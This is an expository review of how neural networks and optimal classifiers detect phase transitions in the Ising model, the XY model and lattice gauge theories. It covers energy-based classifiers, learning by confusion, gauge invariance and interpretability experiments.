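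Arnold and Schäfer also prove that a classifier given the energy instead of the raw configuration has the same best predictions and the same best loss. The probability of a configuration is the probability of its energy divided by the number of configurations with that energy. This number is the same at every temperature, so it cancels from the formula for p(x).

Replacing the raw spins with their energy makes the optimum much easier to reach. By the paper's count, a 60 × 60 lattice has 2^3600 configurations but only 3,599 different energies. With energies as input, 100 snapshots per temperature were enough for nearly converged results. With raw spins, hardly any disordered snapshot would occur twice, and a network with enough capacity could reduce its training loss to zero by memorizing all the snapshots.

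Physicists who know the Hamiltonian can classify phases without a neural network. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues build a generative classifier by making a histogram of the sufficient statistic at each parameter setting, then using Bayes' rule to calculate the label probabilities from the histograms. On a 20 × 20 Ising lattice with two couplings, the classifier reproduced the exact phase boundaries. The researchers also prove that ordinary trained classifiers approach the same predictions, but only in the limit of infinite data and capacity.

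### Where the best classifier puts the transition

A classifier can be the best possible at reproducing its labels and still put the transition in the wrong place. With two training temperatures, the log-odds are zero at the energy

E* = −(ln Z₂ − ln Z₁)/(β₂ − β₁)

The derivative of ln Z with respect to β is minus the mean energy, so E* is the mean energy averaged over all β between the two training values. The definition of this average does not involve the critical temperature. For T = 1.6 and T = 2.9, E* is −1.55 per site, which is the mean energy at about T = 2.20. That temperature is fairly close to T_c = 2.269, but other training temperatures would give a different result.

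Arnold and Schäfer examined an extreme choice. They simulated a 60 × 60 lattice at temperatures from 0.05 to 10, with 100,000 snapshots at each, and used only the lowest and the highest temperature as training data. They took the transition to be where the average output changes fastest. If the cold training temperature is zero, all cold snapshots are ground states, with every spin aligned. The best classifier then gives a probability of almost 1 for "cold" to a ground state and 0 to everything else. Its average output at temperature T is

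P_T(ground state) / (1 + P_hot(ground state))

The second term in the denominator is negligible on a large lattice, so the output follows the probability that the magnet is in a ground state.

This probability has little to do with the phase transition. At low temperature, each spin points the wrong way with a probability of about e^(−8/T), so the probability that all N spins point the right way is roughly exp(−N e^(−8/T)). It falls to 37% at T = 8/ln N, which is 1.74 on a 10 × 10 lattice, 0.98 on a 60 × 60 lattice and 0.58 on a 1,000 × 1,000 lattice. In Arnold and Schäfer's calculations, the indicated transition temperature therefore moved toward zero as the lattice grew.

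The predicted transition temperature drifts all the way to zero only if the cold data contain nothing but ground states. Any sample one could collect at T = 0.05 meets this condition, and Arnold and Schäfer assigned energies absent from the training data to the hot class. With unlimited data at T = 0.05, the threshold E* would be −1.975 per site. The best classifier would then classify a 60 × 60 lattice with up to about 11 isolated reversed spins as cold, and on ever larger lattices its predicted transition would settle near T = 1.35, still far below the true value.

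In *Machine learning phase transitions*, Arnold, Lörch and colleagues (2023) divided the whole temperature range into a cold and a hot class at five points between 0.75 and 3.75 and calculated the best classifier for each. The rate of change of the classifier's average output peaked at a temperature that moved with the dividing point. When they divided the range almost exactly at T_c, the peak correctly located T_c and was the highest of the five. They therefore recommend trying many dividing points and using the highest peak to locate the transition.

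### Why small networks find the right temperature

According to Arnold and Schäfer, Carrasquilla and Melko got accurate values of T_c because their networks, which were small and had a penalty on large weights, had limited capacity.

They tested the effect of capacity mainly on networks that predict the temperature as a number. The best possible network for this task produces two peaks in their measure of the transition, one at T_c and a larger one that coincides with the misplaced peak of the supervised classifier. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 2 to 2,048 units on data from the 60 × 60 lattice:

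- Networks with 2 or 8 units showed a single clear peak at T_c, even after 10,000 passes through the data.
- The network with 2,048 units had a sharp peak near T_c early in training, but with further training the peak washed out and the output approached the optimum.
- With a weight penalty of intermediate strength, the large network kept its peak at T_c. A stronger penalty made its output flat, and a weaker one let it approach the optimum.

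Supervised classifiers reportedly behave similarly. The small networks underfitted, and this helped them find the transition. The large networks were not overfitting in the usual sense, since with this much data the training and test losses were practically equal. Restricting the capacity does not always help. In the Ising gauge theory, it moves the indicated temperature away from the correct one.

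Small networks probably succeed in the Ising model because they can only produce a gradual function of their input. The average of such a function changes fastest where the average input does, and the mean energy of the Ising model changes fastest at T_c. A large network can instead place a very steep step at the ground-state energy, where the step gives a lower loss.

The networks in these tests received the energy as input, not the spins. The tests show that limited capacity can move the indicated transition to T_c, but they cannot show that it makes a network compute the magnetization. Since |m| also changes fastest near T_c, a network that finds the correct critical temperature could be using either the energy or the magnetization. The evidence linking capacity to the magnetization comes from the earlier experiments with raw spins, in which small fully connected networks tended to compute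 the magnetization, which takes fewer hidden units than the energy. If the training temperatures are also far apart, using the magnetization instead of the energy barely reduces accuracy. So when a small network computes the magnetization, its capacity and the training temperatures partly explain why, and one cannot conclude that the magnetization is the best quantity for the task.

### Learning by confusion

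In *Learning phase transitions by confusion*, Van Nieuwenburg, Liu and Huber (2016) proposed another way to locate a transition, which does not require choosing training regions. Suchsland and Wessel later used it to compare networks against simple cutoffs. For each trial temperature T*, the method labels snapshots from below T* "cold" and those from above it "hot", then trains a new network on these labels. The network's accuracy shows how well this division suits the data.

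If T* lies at either end of the range, all snapshots have the same label and the accuracy is trivially 100%. Suppose the network can distinguish the two phases but not temperatures within a phase, and the range runs from 0 to 10. If T* = 4, the disordered snapshots between T_c = 2.27 and 4 are labeled "cold", but the network can't distinguish them from those above 4. It does best by classifying all disordered snapshots as hot, which gets 17% of the data wrong. If T* = T_c, it makes no errors. The plot of accuracy against T* is therefore shaped like a W, with the middle peak at the transition. For a system with only one phase, the plot has no middle peak and is shaped like a V.

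The best classifier can also distinguish temperatures within a phase, so it is less confused than this, but Arnold and Schäfer found that its accuracy still peaks at the critical temperature of the Ising model for various lattice sizes. The heat capacity C, the rate at which the mean energy rises with temperature, explains why. A change δT in temperature shifts the mean energy by C δT, while the energy of individual snapshots fluctuates by T√C. The classifier therefore confuses temperatures within about

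δT ≈ T/√C

of the trial temperature. This window is narrowest where C/T² is largest, which on a large lattice is at T_c, because the heat capacity of the two-dimensional Ising model diverges there. Supervised training at two distant temperatures lacks this property because it includes no snapshots from near the transition.

Arnold, Lörch and colleagues turn this into a general result by means of the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probabilities of the snapshots respond to a small change in a parameter γ:

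F(γ) = average of (∂ ln P(x|γ)/∂γ)²

When γ is the temperature of a system in equilibrium, F equals C/T². The quantity √F is a proven upper bound on the measures of a transition used in supervised learning, temperature prediction and a local version of learning by confusion, which compares only adjacent temperatures (after rescaling by the temperature step). For a 60 × 60 Ising lattice, with the supervised classes divided at T_c, all three measures came fairly close to this bound and peaked at the same place.

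So even where learning by confusion gives the right answer, a good classifier finds the transition through the energy and its fluctuations, without any order parameter. The method fails when the heat capacity peaks away from the transition. In the XY model, the transition occurs when vortices unbind, and the heat capacity has no peak at the transition temperature of 0.893. On a 60 × 60 lattice, the best classifier's accuracy peaked at a temperature of about 1.0, where the heat capacity also peaked. The high value that Suchsland and Wessel obtained for this model was therefore not a sign of poor training, since a perfect network would also have overestimated the transition temperature.

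Richter-Laskowska, Kurpas and Maśka (2022), in *The Learning by Confusion approach to identification of discontinuous phase transitions*, applied the method to three models whose transitions can be abrupt. At an abrupt transition, two phases can coexist at the same temperature, which may confuse the network further, but their calculations indicated that other features of abrupt transitions reduce the method's effectiveness more. *Exploring neural network training strategies to determine phase transitions* (2020) cautions that the method can also detect changes in the data that are not phase transitions.

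Physicists still use and improve the procedure. *Fast Detection of Phase Transitions with Multi-Task Learning-by-Confusion* (2023) replaces the separate networks for each trial temperature with a single network with many output classes, and reports a significant speed-up on the Ising model. *Confusion-driven machine learning of structural phases of a flexible, magnetic Stockmayer polymer* (2025) labels configurations of a simulated polymer by their energy instead of their temperature. With these labels, a network that computed the energy exactly would be right at every trial value, and the curve would have no peak. The method can work there only if the network does not compute the energy exactly and relies on the polymer's structure.

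### What the order parameter has that the energy lacks

The argument for the energy applies only to assigning snapshots of a known model to the temperatures used in training. Physicists usually want to know which phase a system is in, and for that the order parameter has advantages that the cross-entropy loss does not measure.

One advantage of the order parameter is that its meaning carries over to other models. At the critical temperature, the energy per site is −1.41 J on the square lattice and −2 J on the triangular lattice, so an energy threshold that is correct for one is wrong for the other. If J doubles, the threshold doubles. By contrast, the magnetization of an infinite Ising ferromagnet vanishes at the transition, whatever the lattice or coupling strength. In finite systems, the threshold for |m| that Kim and Kim studied shrinks at the same rate on both lattices as the system grows.

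The order parameter also identifies which symmetry breaks. A magnet that points up and one that points down have the same energy, so measuring the energy cannot show that the cold phase has two versions or that reversing all spins turns one into the other.

Calculating the magnetization takes only a snapshot, but calculating the energy also requires the Hamiltonian. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues acknowledge that their sufficient statistic depends on full knowledge of the Hamiltonian, which is realistic for simulations but often not for experiments. A network does not need to be given the Hamiltonian, but if it learns the energy from labelled snapshots, it learns the energy function of the physical model that produced them.

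The theory of optimal classifiers does not yet explain why networks trained on one model often succeed on another, and Arnold and Schäfer leave this as an open problem. In the theory, the best predictions depend only on the probabilities of the snapshots in the training model, not on how similar the snapshots are. Arnold and Schäfer also see a mismatch between the loss functions in use and the goal of finding transitions. They ask whether a modified loss, or explicit constraints on the network, could make the optimal classifier mark the transition correctly where it now fails.

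## Why must a correct classifier of a gauge theory use gauge-invariant quantities?

The best possible classifier depends on a snapshot only through its energy, which is gauge-invariant, so it gives the same output for every configuration in a gauge orbit. Real networks fall short of this classifier, and many of the Ising networks computed something other than the energy, but the gauge symmetry restricts them too. The argument for this combines theorems about probabilities and losses with inferences about what training does.

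### Gauge copies share a label and a probability

The configurations in a gauge orbit are gauge copies of one another, so they all represent the same physical state. If the correct label depends only on the physical state, they all have the same correct label, and a classifier that labels every copy correctly gives the same answer throughout the orbit.

Phase classifiers do not quite fit this description, because their labels record the temperature of a simulation, and the same configuration can occur at two temperatures. For example, the Ising gauge theory on a periodic 3 × 3 lattice has 18 links and therefore 2^18 = 262,144 configurations, of which 1,024 are ground states, with every plaquette equal to +1. If the cold class is sampled at T = 0, it contains only ground states. If the hot class is sampled at infinite temperature, where all configurations are equally likely, on average one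 hot snapshot in 256 is also a ground state, so no classifier can label every snapshot correctly.

A gauge transformation doesn't change a configuration's energy, so it doesn't change its Boltzmann weight at any temperature. Configurations related by gauge transformations are therefore equally probable within the cold data and within the hot data, so the best output for "hot", P₁/(P₁ + P₂), is the same for all of them. On the 3 × 3 lattice, each ground state has a probability of 1/1,024 at T = 0 and 1/262,144 at infinite temperature. The best classifier therefore gives every ground state a 256/257, or 99.6%, probability of being cold, and every other configuration a probability of zero.

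When the links carry matrices, probabilities become densities, so gauge transformations must also preserve volume in the space of configurations. They do, because lattice theories weight the matrices by the Haar measure, the uniform distribution on the group, which doesn't change when the matrices are multiplied by a fixed matrix.

*Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) states the theorem that the best prediction is constant on orbits. The theorem holds for cross-entropy and every other strictly proper scoring rule, meaning every loss whose average is smallest only when the predicted probabilities are the true ones.

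### Averaging over gauge copies

A trained network usually gives somewhat different outputs for gauge-equivalent copies of a configuration. Averaging its outputs over every copy in the orbit produces a gauge-invariant classifier. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) calls this mean the orbit average. The averaged classifier never has a higher expected cross-entropy than the original network.

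Averaging a network's output over a gauge orbit cannot increase the expected loss, because the loss is a convex function of the output. For a snapshot with label 1, an output p gives a loss of −ln p, whose graph curves upward. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function over several points is at least as large as the function's value at the average point. Suppose that an orbit had only two configurations, both equally likely, and that the network gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The expected loss would be (0.105 + 0.693)/2 = 0.399. Replacing both outputs with their average, 0.7, would reduce it to 0.357. If the label were 0 instead, averaging would reduce the loss from 1.498 to 1.204.

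This calculation holds only if the copies are equally probable under each label. If label 1 came mostly with the first configuration and label 0 mostly with the second, the original outputs would contain useful information and averaging them would destroy it.

The logarithm is strictly concave, so averaging a network's outputs over each gauge orbit lowers the expected loss whenever those outputs differ within an orbit. Averaging therefore turns any gauge-dependent network into a gauge-invariant one with lower expected loss. Chlon and Chlon (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity*, prove the inequality for the logarithmic loss, and Chen and colleagues prove it for convex losses. *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2025) contains a similar lemma. Chen and colleagues also show that the variance of any output is the variance of its orbit average plus the average variance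 within orbits. In a gauge theory, the variance within orbits is noise, because the label does not depend on position within an orbit.

The cross-entropy is also convex in the log-odds ξ, so averaging the log-odds over an orbit instead of the probabilities cannot raise the expected loss either.

Nobody can compute the full average on a lattice of realistic size, because an orbit on a 16 × 16 lattice contains 2^255 configurations. A practical substitute is data augmentation, applying random gauge transformations to the training snapshots. Chen and colleagues show that this amounts to minimizing a loss averaged over orbits. The resulting network is usually only close to invariant. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) reports that the outputs of networks trained on augmented data still vary slightly across equivalent inputs, such as images rotated by 90 degrees, and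 that this variance may not stay small on data unlike the training data.

So a better, gauge-invariant classifier provably exists. Because training reduces the loss, it is reasonable to infer, though not proven, that training will move a network toward this classifier.

### Closed loops are the only invariants

A gauge-invariant classifier may use any function that is constant on gauge orbits. In the Ising gauge theory, every such function is a function of the products of spins around closed loops. One can check this on the 3 × 3 lattice by counting.

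With nine sites, each orbit contains 2^9/2 = 256 configurations, so the 262,144 configurations form 1,024 orbits. The lattice has nine plaquettes. Each link belongs to two of them, so the product of all nine is always +1, and any eight determine the ninth. The lattice also has winding loops, such as the product of the three links along a row or a column. Eight plaquettes, one horizontal winding loop and one vertical one are ten independent signs, with 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, the same as the number of orbits.

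| | 3 × 3 lattice | 16 × 16 lattice |
|---|---|---|
| Links | 18 | 512 |
| Configurations | 2^18 | 2^512 |
| Configurations in each orbit | 2^8 | 2^255 |
| Orbits | 2^10 | 2^257 |
| Independent plaquettes | 8 | 255 |
| Independent winding loops | 2 | 2 |

Two configurations with the same ten signs belong to the same orbit, although the equal counts alone do not prove this. The ten signs determine the value of every closed loop, because every closed loop on the lattice is a product of plaquettes and the two winding loops. Let σ and σ′ be two configurations with the same ten signs, and let τ be the result of multiplying them link by link. Every closed loop in τ then equals +1. Let s = +1 at one site, and at every other site let s be the product of τ along a path from the first site. The choice of path doesn't matter, because two paths to the same site together form a closed loop. The value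 of τ on the link between sites i and j is then sᵢsⱼ, so flipping all the links at each site with s = −1, one site at a time, turns σ into σ′.

The ground states have all plaquettes equal to +1, so only the two winding loops distinguish them, and they form four orbits. On a 16 × 16 lattice, these four physical states correspond to about 2.3 × 10^77 arrays of numbers. A network trained to recognise ground states has to classify all these arrays the same way, even though it trains on only a tiny fraction of them.

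Rayat and Chern (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks in the Wilson Loop Representation*, use the same fact for abelian gauge theories, where the order of multiplication along a loop does not matter. They give their network plaquettes and winding loops as input instead of links, so nothing it computes can depend on the gauge. These inputs keep all the physical information.

When the links are SU(2) matrices, the traces of the plaquettes do not determine the traces of larger loops. Suppose A and B are the products of the links around two neighbouring plaquettes, starting from a shared corner and going in the same direction. The loop around the pair then has the trace of AB. If A and B are both iτ₃, each has trace 0 and the larger loop has trace −2. If A is iτ₃ and B is iτ₁, each again has trace 0, but the larger loop also has trace 0.

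Even so, loops suffice if one includes all of them. Lévy (2018) proves this in *Wilson loops in the light of spin networks* for SU(n) and several other families of matrix groups, on any finite lattice. If two configurations have the same value for every Wilson loop, they lie in the same orbit. Sums and products of Wilson loops can also approximate every continuous gauge-invariant function to any accuracy. The harder part of the proof is to show that the traces of all loops through one site determine the matrices of those loops, up to a common change of basis. A matrix version of the path construction above then extends the result to the whole lattice.

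Physicists had studied the question long before. *On the structure of gauge invariant classical observables in lattice gauge theories* (1980) is an early paper on it, and *The Reconstruction of Gauge Potentials From Wilson Loops* (1981) settles which sets of numbers can be the Wilson loops of some gauge field. The numbers must satisfy certain identities, the Mandelstam constraints, of which the simplest example for SU(2) is

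tr A · tr B = tr(AB) + tr(AB⁻¹).

These identities also mean that the full set of loops is highly redundant, unlike the ten signs of the 3 × 3 lattice.

According to *The dual of pure non-Abelian lattice gauge theory*, the general invariant of a non-Abelian theory is a spin network, whose lines can branch, rather than a single loop. This is compatible with Lévy's theorem because Lévy shows that, for the groups the theorem covers, every spin network is a sum of products of Wilson loops.

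Because Wilson loops are a complete set of gauge-invariant quantities, any gauge-invariant network output is some function of them. Reporting that such a classifier "uses Wilson loops" therefore adds information only if the report specifies which loops the network uses and how it combines them.

### Elitzur's theorem and the lowest-order signal

Because σ² = 1, any function of the links in the Ising gauge theory is a sum of products of different links, each with its own coefficient. If a product contains an odd number of the links at some site, a gauge transformation there reverses its sign without changing the energy, so the product averages to zero at every temperature. Only products with an even number of links at every site, which consist of closed loops, can have a non-zero average. Averaging a classifier's log-odds over gauge orbits likewise removes every term in its expansion that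 is not made of closed loops and keeps the rest.

This symmetry argument is enough on a finite lattice. An infinite lattice also requires Elitzur's theorem (1975), which rules out the system settling into some gauge copies and avoiding others, the way a large magnet stays up or down. Muramatsu (2009), in *Lattice gauge theory*, gives a short proof for the Ising gauge theory. The proof adds a weak field h that favours links with σ = +1 by multiplying the Boltzmann weight by e^(hΣσ), takes the lattice size to infinity, and only then reduces h to zero. In an Ising magnet below T_c, this procedure leaves a non-zero magnetization.

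In the gauge theory, a transformation at one end of a link affects only the 2d links at that site, where d is the dimension of the lattice. It changes the field term by at most 4dh, and one can deduce from this that

|average of σ| ≤ (e^(4dh) − 1)/2.

The bound is the same for every lattice size and vanishes as h goes to zero. In two dimensions with h = 0.01, it is about 0.04. The same reasoning gives no useful bound for a magnet, because reversing all N spins can change the field term by 2Nh, which grows without limit as the lattice grows. *Impossibility of spontaneously breaking local symmetries and the sign problem* (2003) points out that the existing proofs of Elitzur's theorem also require positive weights. The Boltzmann weights of ordinary Monte Carlo snapshots are always positive.

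The result means that a classifier cannot distinguish the phases by the averages of single links or of products of two or three links, because these averages are zero in both classes. The lowest-order product whose average depends on temperature is the plaquette, which has four links. (A winding loop on the 3 × 3 lattice has only three links, but its average is also zero, because reversing all the horizontal links between two neighbouring columns of sites changes the sign of every horizontal winding loop and leaves every plaquette unchanged.) In the Ising magnet, by comparison, products of only two spins have different averages in the two phases.

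The log-odds of logistic regression, the simplest classifier, are a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Averaging these log-odds over gauge orbits cannot raise the expected loss, and it removes every link term, leaving only the constant. The best possible logistic regression therefore gives the same output for every input and has a loss of ln 2, the same as guessing. On lattices at least four sites wide, this also holds when the log-odds include products of two or three links.

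A similar result holds for units with a small receptive field. In any group of links that contains no closed loop, all combinations of +1 and −1 are equally likely at every temperature, because every product of links from the group averages to zero. A unit with only three of a plaquette's four links as input therefore receives the same random noise in both classes. Later layers can still extract information about the class by combining the outputs of several such units.

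These statements about averages and losses are theorems. They plausibly make gauge theories harder to learn than magnets, because a network that has not yet found the four-link product cannot use simpler correlations to lower its loss. This is an inference about training, however, and the amount of difficulty depends on the network and the training method.

### Limits of the argument

This assumes that the data contain gauge copies with equal probability, which simulations do not guarantee. Suppose a Metropolis simulation of the Ising gauge theory at T = 0 starts with every link equal to +1. Flipping any one link would raise the energy by 4J, so the algorithm rejects every flip, and every cold snapshot is the same array of +1s. A network could separate these snapshots from hot ones by the average link, which is not gauge-invariant, but it would fail on other gauge copies of the same ground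 state. Applying a random gauge transformation to each snapshot removes the problem.

Physicists also sometimes fix the gauge by using a rule to choose one copy from each orbit. Muramatsu describes the temporal gauge, which sets the links in the time direction to +1 (on a periodic lattice, all but one row of them). A plaquette then reduces to the product of its two remaining links. A network trained on such data could classify correctly using these two-link products, but a random gauge transformation would randomize them.

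Limited capacity is another exception. The averaging theorem compares a classifier with its orbit average, but a network of a given size may be unable to compute that average. Chlon and Chlon show that the best model of limited size can then break a symmetry of the task. In one of their examples, the score for two directions x and y in space should depend only on the angle between them. The cosine of that angle, x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃, takes three products. A model with only two products does best by leaving out one axis, even though its score then changes when both directions rotate together. The only rotation-invariant alternative with two products is a constant. Chlon and Chlon also trained attention heads, the parts of language models that compare pairs of inputs, to reproduce a rotation-invariant score. With a squared-error loss, the heads were symmetric at sizes 1, 4, 9 and 16 and broke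 the symmetry at all other sizes up to 20, as the theory predicts. These results concern models that compare two inputs, so they do not prove that small phase classifiers break gauge symmetry, but they show that the averaging theorem alone cannot rule it out.

The argument also restricts only the output of a network, not its hidden units. Let s be the sum of the four links of a plaquette. Their product is then

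σ₁σ₂σ₃σ₄ = ||s| − 2| − 1

which a network can compute with a few hidden units that each receive s. The sum s is not gauge-invariant, since flipping the links at one corner of a plaquette can change it from 4 to 0. In both cases the formula gives +1. A hidden unit that responds to gauge transformations is therefore no evidence that the classifier's output does.

Even in a network that respects gauge symmetry by design, hidden values can depend on the gauge. In *Lattice gauge equivariant convolutional neural networks*, Favoni, Ipp and colleagues (2021) built a network whose hidden layers contain products of matrices around closed loops. These products change under gauge transformations, and the output becomes invariant only after a later layer takes their trace. Keeping the full matrices until then lets the network multiply small loops into larger ones, which it could not do with traces alone.

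Gauge symmetry leaves many invariant quantities for a classifier to use. Even on the 3 × 3 lattice, a gauge-invariant classifier can assign either label to each of the 1,024 orbits, so there are 2^1024, or about 10^308, possible classifiers. Highly accurate classifiers can still use different invariant quantities. To distinguish T = 0 from infinite temperature on a 16 × 16 lattice, a network could test whether 20 particular plaquettes all equal +1 and ignore the other 236. It would recognise every ground state and misclassify only about one in a million infinite-temperature snapshots. A network that computed the total energy would be even more accurate, but a test set of ordinary size would be too small to show the difference.

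The same ambiguity exists in SU(2) gauge theory, where the total energy, Wilson loops of every size and the Polyakov loop are all gauge-invariant and all vary with the coupling. Boyda and colleagues found that their network built the trace of a product of matrices around a closed loop in the time direction. But they had trained it to predict this quantity, the Polyakov loop, so the training target already specified which invariant to compute, whereas a phase label would not.

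## Do networks trained on the Ising gauge theory detect loops or local constraints?

A ground state of the two-dimensional Ising gauge theory has a local and a non-local description. Locally, every plaquette is satisfied, meaning that the product of its four links is +1. The non-local description comes from drawing a short line across every link with σ = −1. A satisfied plaquette has an even number of these links, so the lines that enter it can pair up. In a violated plaquette, where the product is −1, one line is left over and ends there. A ground state is therefore a pattern of closed loops, some of which may run all the way around the periodic lattice. These loops are not Wilson loops, which are products of links, although some papers use the same name for both.

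Castelnovo and Chamon explain what makes these states topological in *Topological order and topological entropy in classical systems*. The signs of the two loops that wind around the lattice divide the ground states into four types. No local measurement can tell the types apart, and changing one into another without violating a plaquette requires flipping a whole row of links at once. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) concludes that systems with such non-local correlations are hard for any phase classifier.

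A network could separate ground states from random configurations by checking plaquettes or by following extended loops. Both methods give the same labels, because all the lines close if and only if all the plaquettes are satisfied.

### The first experiment

Carrasquilla and Melko trained their networks on snapshots of a 16 × 16 lattice with 512 links, taken at zero temperature and at infinite temperature, where every link is random. The fully connected network with 100 hidden units, which had worked well for the Ising magnet, classified only about 50% of new snapshots correctly, no better than guessing. Carrasquilla and Melko suggest that it overfitted the training data.

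The network was large enough for the task. Four hidden units can compute a plaquette product from the sum of its links, so 100 units could check 25 plaquettes, and almost no random configuration would pass all 25 checks. Training did not find this solution or any other, probably because products of fewer than four links are uncorrelated with the label.

A convolutional network classified all 10,000 test snapshots correctly. Its first layer had 64 filters, each covering the horizontal and vertical links of 2 × 2 neighbouring sites, and a fully connected layer of 64 units followed. Each filter covers eight links, four of which form a complete plaquette. Because the network applies each filter at all 256 positions, every snapshot provides 256 examples of the same four-link pattern, whereas a fully connected network has to learn each plaquette separately.

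### Ground states with broken constraints or broken loops

Carrasquilla and Melko then altered the ground states in the test set to find out which description the convolutional network used.

In one set, they flipped links in a regular pattern, one link for every two plaquettes or one for every eight. This violates many plaquettes but preserves the topological order. The altered states still come in four types that no local measurement can distinguish, and they are the ground states of a similar model in which some plaquettes have lower energy when their product is −1. The network classified most of them as hot. Accuracy on the test set fell to 50% with the dense pattern and 55% with the sparse one. If the network classified all the hot snapshots correctly, it also classified as hot all of the altered ground states in the dense case and about 90% in the sparse case.

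For the other set, Carrasquilla and Melko cut ground states into four pieces and joined pieces from different states. Every plaquette inside a piece is still satisfied, but the lines no longer match at the cuts, which breaks the extended loops. The network classified these configurations as ground states with high confidence. They conclude that the network uses only the local constraints.

Counting violated plaquettes makes this conclusion more precise. Flipping one link violates the two plaquettes it belongs to. If the four pieces are 8 × 8 squares, 60 plaquettes lie across the cuts, and about half of them are violated by chance.

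| Configuration | Violated plaquettes out of 256 | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Ground state | 0 | cold |
| Four stitched pieces | about 30 | cold |
| One flipped link per eight plaquettes | up to 64 | mostly hot |
| One flipped link per two plaquettes | up to 256 | hot |
| Infinite temperature | 128, give or take 8 | hot |

The network therefore behaved as if it had a threshold somewhere between 30 and 64 violated plaquettes, which amounts to a threshold on the energy. The best possible classifier treats any configuration with even one violated plaquette as hot. The difference does not show up on ordinary test data, because practically no random configuration has fewer than 80 violations.

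The violations lie along the cuts in the stitched configurations but are spread evenly in the other altered set, so their positions may have mattered as well as their number. A network that used slightly larger Wilson loops, such as those around two neighbouring plaquettes, would probably have classified both sets the same way. The experiment does rule out a network that depends on extended loops or on the topological order.

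### A network that checks every plaquette

Carrasquilla and Melko built a convolutional network by hand, as they had done for the magnet, to show that local constraints are enough. The four links of a plaquette can form 2⁴ = 16 patterns, eight with product +1 and eight with product −1. The network has one filter for each pattern, with the pattern's four link values as its weights. The filter's weighted sum is 4 if the plaquette matches the pattern exactly and at most 2 if any link differs. The bias is −(2 + δ), where δ is a small positive number, so a filter switches on only for an exact match, and exactly one of the 16 is on at each plaquette.

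The zero-temperature output sums the active filters over the whole lattice, with weight +1 for satisfied patterns and −(L² − L + 1) for violated ones, which is −241 for L = 16. A ground state gives a total of 256. Two violated plaquettes give 254 − 482 = −228, and the output switches off. A single violated plaquette would give 255 − 241 = 14 and leave the output on, but this never happens because the product of all plaquettes on a periodic lattice is +1, so the number of violated plaquettes is always even.

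The hand-built network made no errors on the test sets. Neither did a network of the same design that Carrasquilla and Melko trained from random weights, although its accuracy alone doesn't show that it learned the same filters. The hand-built network proves that checking plaquettes is enough, but it is not an accurate model of the original trained network, because it would reject the stitched configurations that the original accepted.

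It does, however, show clearly how a gauge-invariant output can come from gauge-dependent units. Take a plaquette whose links are all +1 and flip the links at one corner after another:

| Corners flipped so far | Bottom | Right | Top | Left | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | + | + | + | + | +1 |
| lower left | − | + | + | − | +1 |
| lower left, lower right | + | − | + | − | +1 |
| lower left, lower right, upper right | + | + | − | − | +1 |

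Each row activates a different filter, but always one from the satisfied group. Gauge transformations can turn any of the eight satisfied patterns into any other, and the same holds for the eight violated patterns, but they never turn a satisfied pattern into a violated one. Since all the filters in a group have the same output weight, the output doesn't change.

The same thing can be written as a formula. The filter for a pattern t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄ computes

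(1/16)(1 + t₁σ₁)(1 + t₂σ₂)(1 + t₃σ₃)(1 + t₄σ₄)

which is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. Multiplied out, it contains terms with one, two and three links, all of which depend on the gauge. When we add up the eight satisfied filters, these terms cancel and leave ½(1 + σ₁σ₂σ₃σ₄). The cancellation requires equal weights. If a trained network gave the eight filters different weights, its output would vary somewhat between gauge copies.

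The output is also 1 for all four types of ground state, so it doesn't depend on the winding loops. Carrasquilla and Melko note that its values match the amplitudes of a ground state of the toric code, a quantum model built on the same plaquettes. That ground state combines all four types.

### Reading the plaquette from a formula

The altered test sets give only indirect evidence about what a network computes. Ponte and Melko (2017), in *Kernel methods for interpretable machine learning of order parameters*, used a support vector machine, a classifier that can be written out in full. With a polynomial kernel of degree k, it bases its decision on a weighted sum of products of k links, and the weight of each product can be calculated after training.

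On a 5 × 5 lattice with 50 links, again at zero and infinite temperature, classifiers of degree 1, 2 and 3 stayed near 50% accuracy. This agrees with the averaging argument for gauge theories, which also applies to the convex loss that support vector machines minimize. With degree 4, accuracy approached 100% as the number of training snapshots grew. After training on 20,000 snapshots, most of the weights were near zero, but 600 were large. The lattice has 25 plaquettes, and the sum includes each plaquette's product once for each of the 4! = 24 orders of its four links, which gives 25 × 24 = 600 terms. If these weights are about equal, the classifier computes the energy, up to a constant factor and an added constant.

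The kernel's degree had already narrowed the choice of products. On this lattice, plaquettes are the only products of four links whose averages differ between the classes, and a kernel of degree 6 would also have allowed loops around two plaquettes. Training still had to find 25 plaquettes among 230,300 possible products. On a 16 × 16 lattice, it would have to find 256 among 2.8 billion. This may be why Ponte and Melko needed more snapshots for larger lattices, though they leave the reason open.

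For the Ising magnet, the same method's result depended on the strength of regularization. With degree 2 and strong regularization, the classifier learned the squared magnetization. With weak regularization, it combined each spin only with spins within a limited distance, and its accuracy was very similar. Several weighted sums work about equally well in the magnet because products of spins at many distances differ between the phases. In the gauge theory, Ponte and Melko found the plaquettes even with weak regularization.

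Neural networks designed to be interpretable have since given similar results. In *Speak so a physicist can understand you!*, Cybiński, Enouen and colleagues (2024) introduced TetrisCNN, which has parallel branches with filters of different shapes. Each branch outputs a single number, averaged over the lattice, and a penalty pushes these numbers toward zero, usually more strongly for larger filters. They trained it to predict the inverse temperature of gauge-theory snapshots, with 11 branches and filters up to 3 × 3. Only the 2 × 2 branch remained active, and its value was a linear function of the average plaquette. When the penalty barely favoured small filters, the 2 × 2 branch was still usually dominant, but some larger filters also stayed active and the selection varied more between training runs.

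*Interpretable correlator Transformer for image-like quantum matter data* (Suresh, Schlömer and colleagues, 2024) uses a modified transformer in which each successive layer forms products with one more link. On a 16 × 16 lattice, the network separated ground states from configurations that randomly violated the local constraints with 100% accuracy. In one run it gave the largest weight to the product of the four links of a plaquette, but with other training settings it used products of two or three links from the same plaquette.

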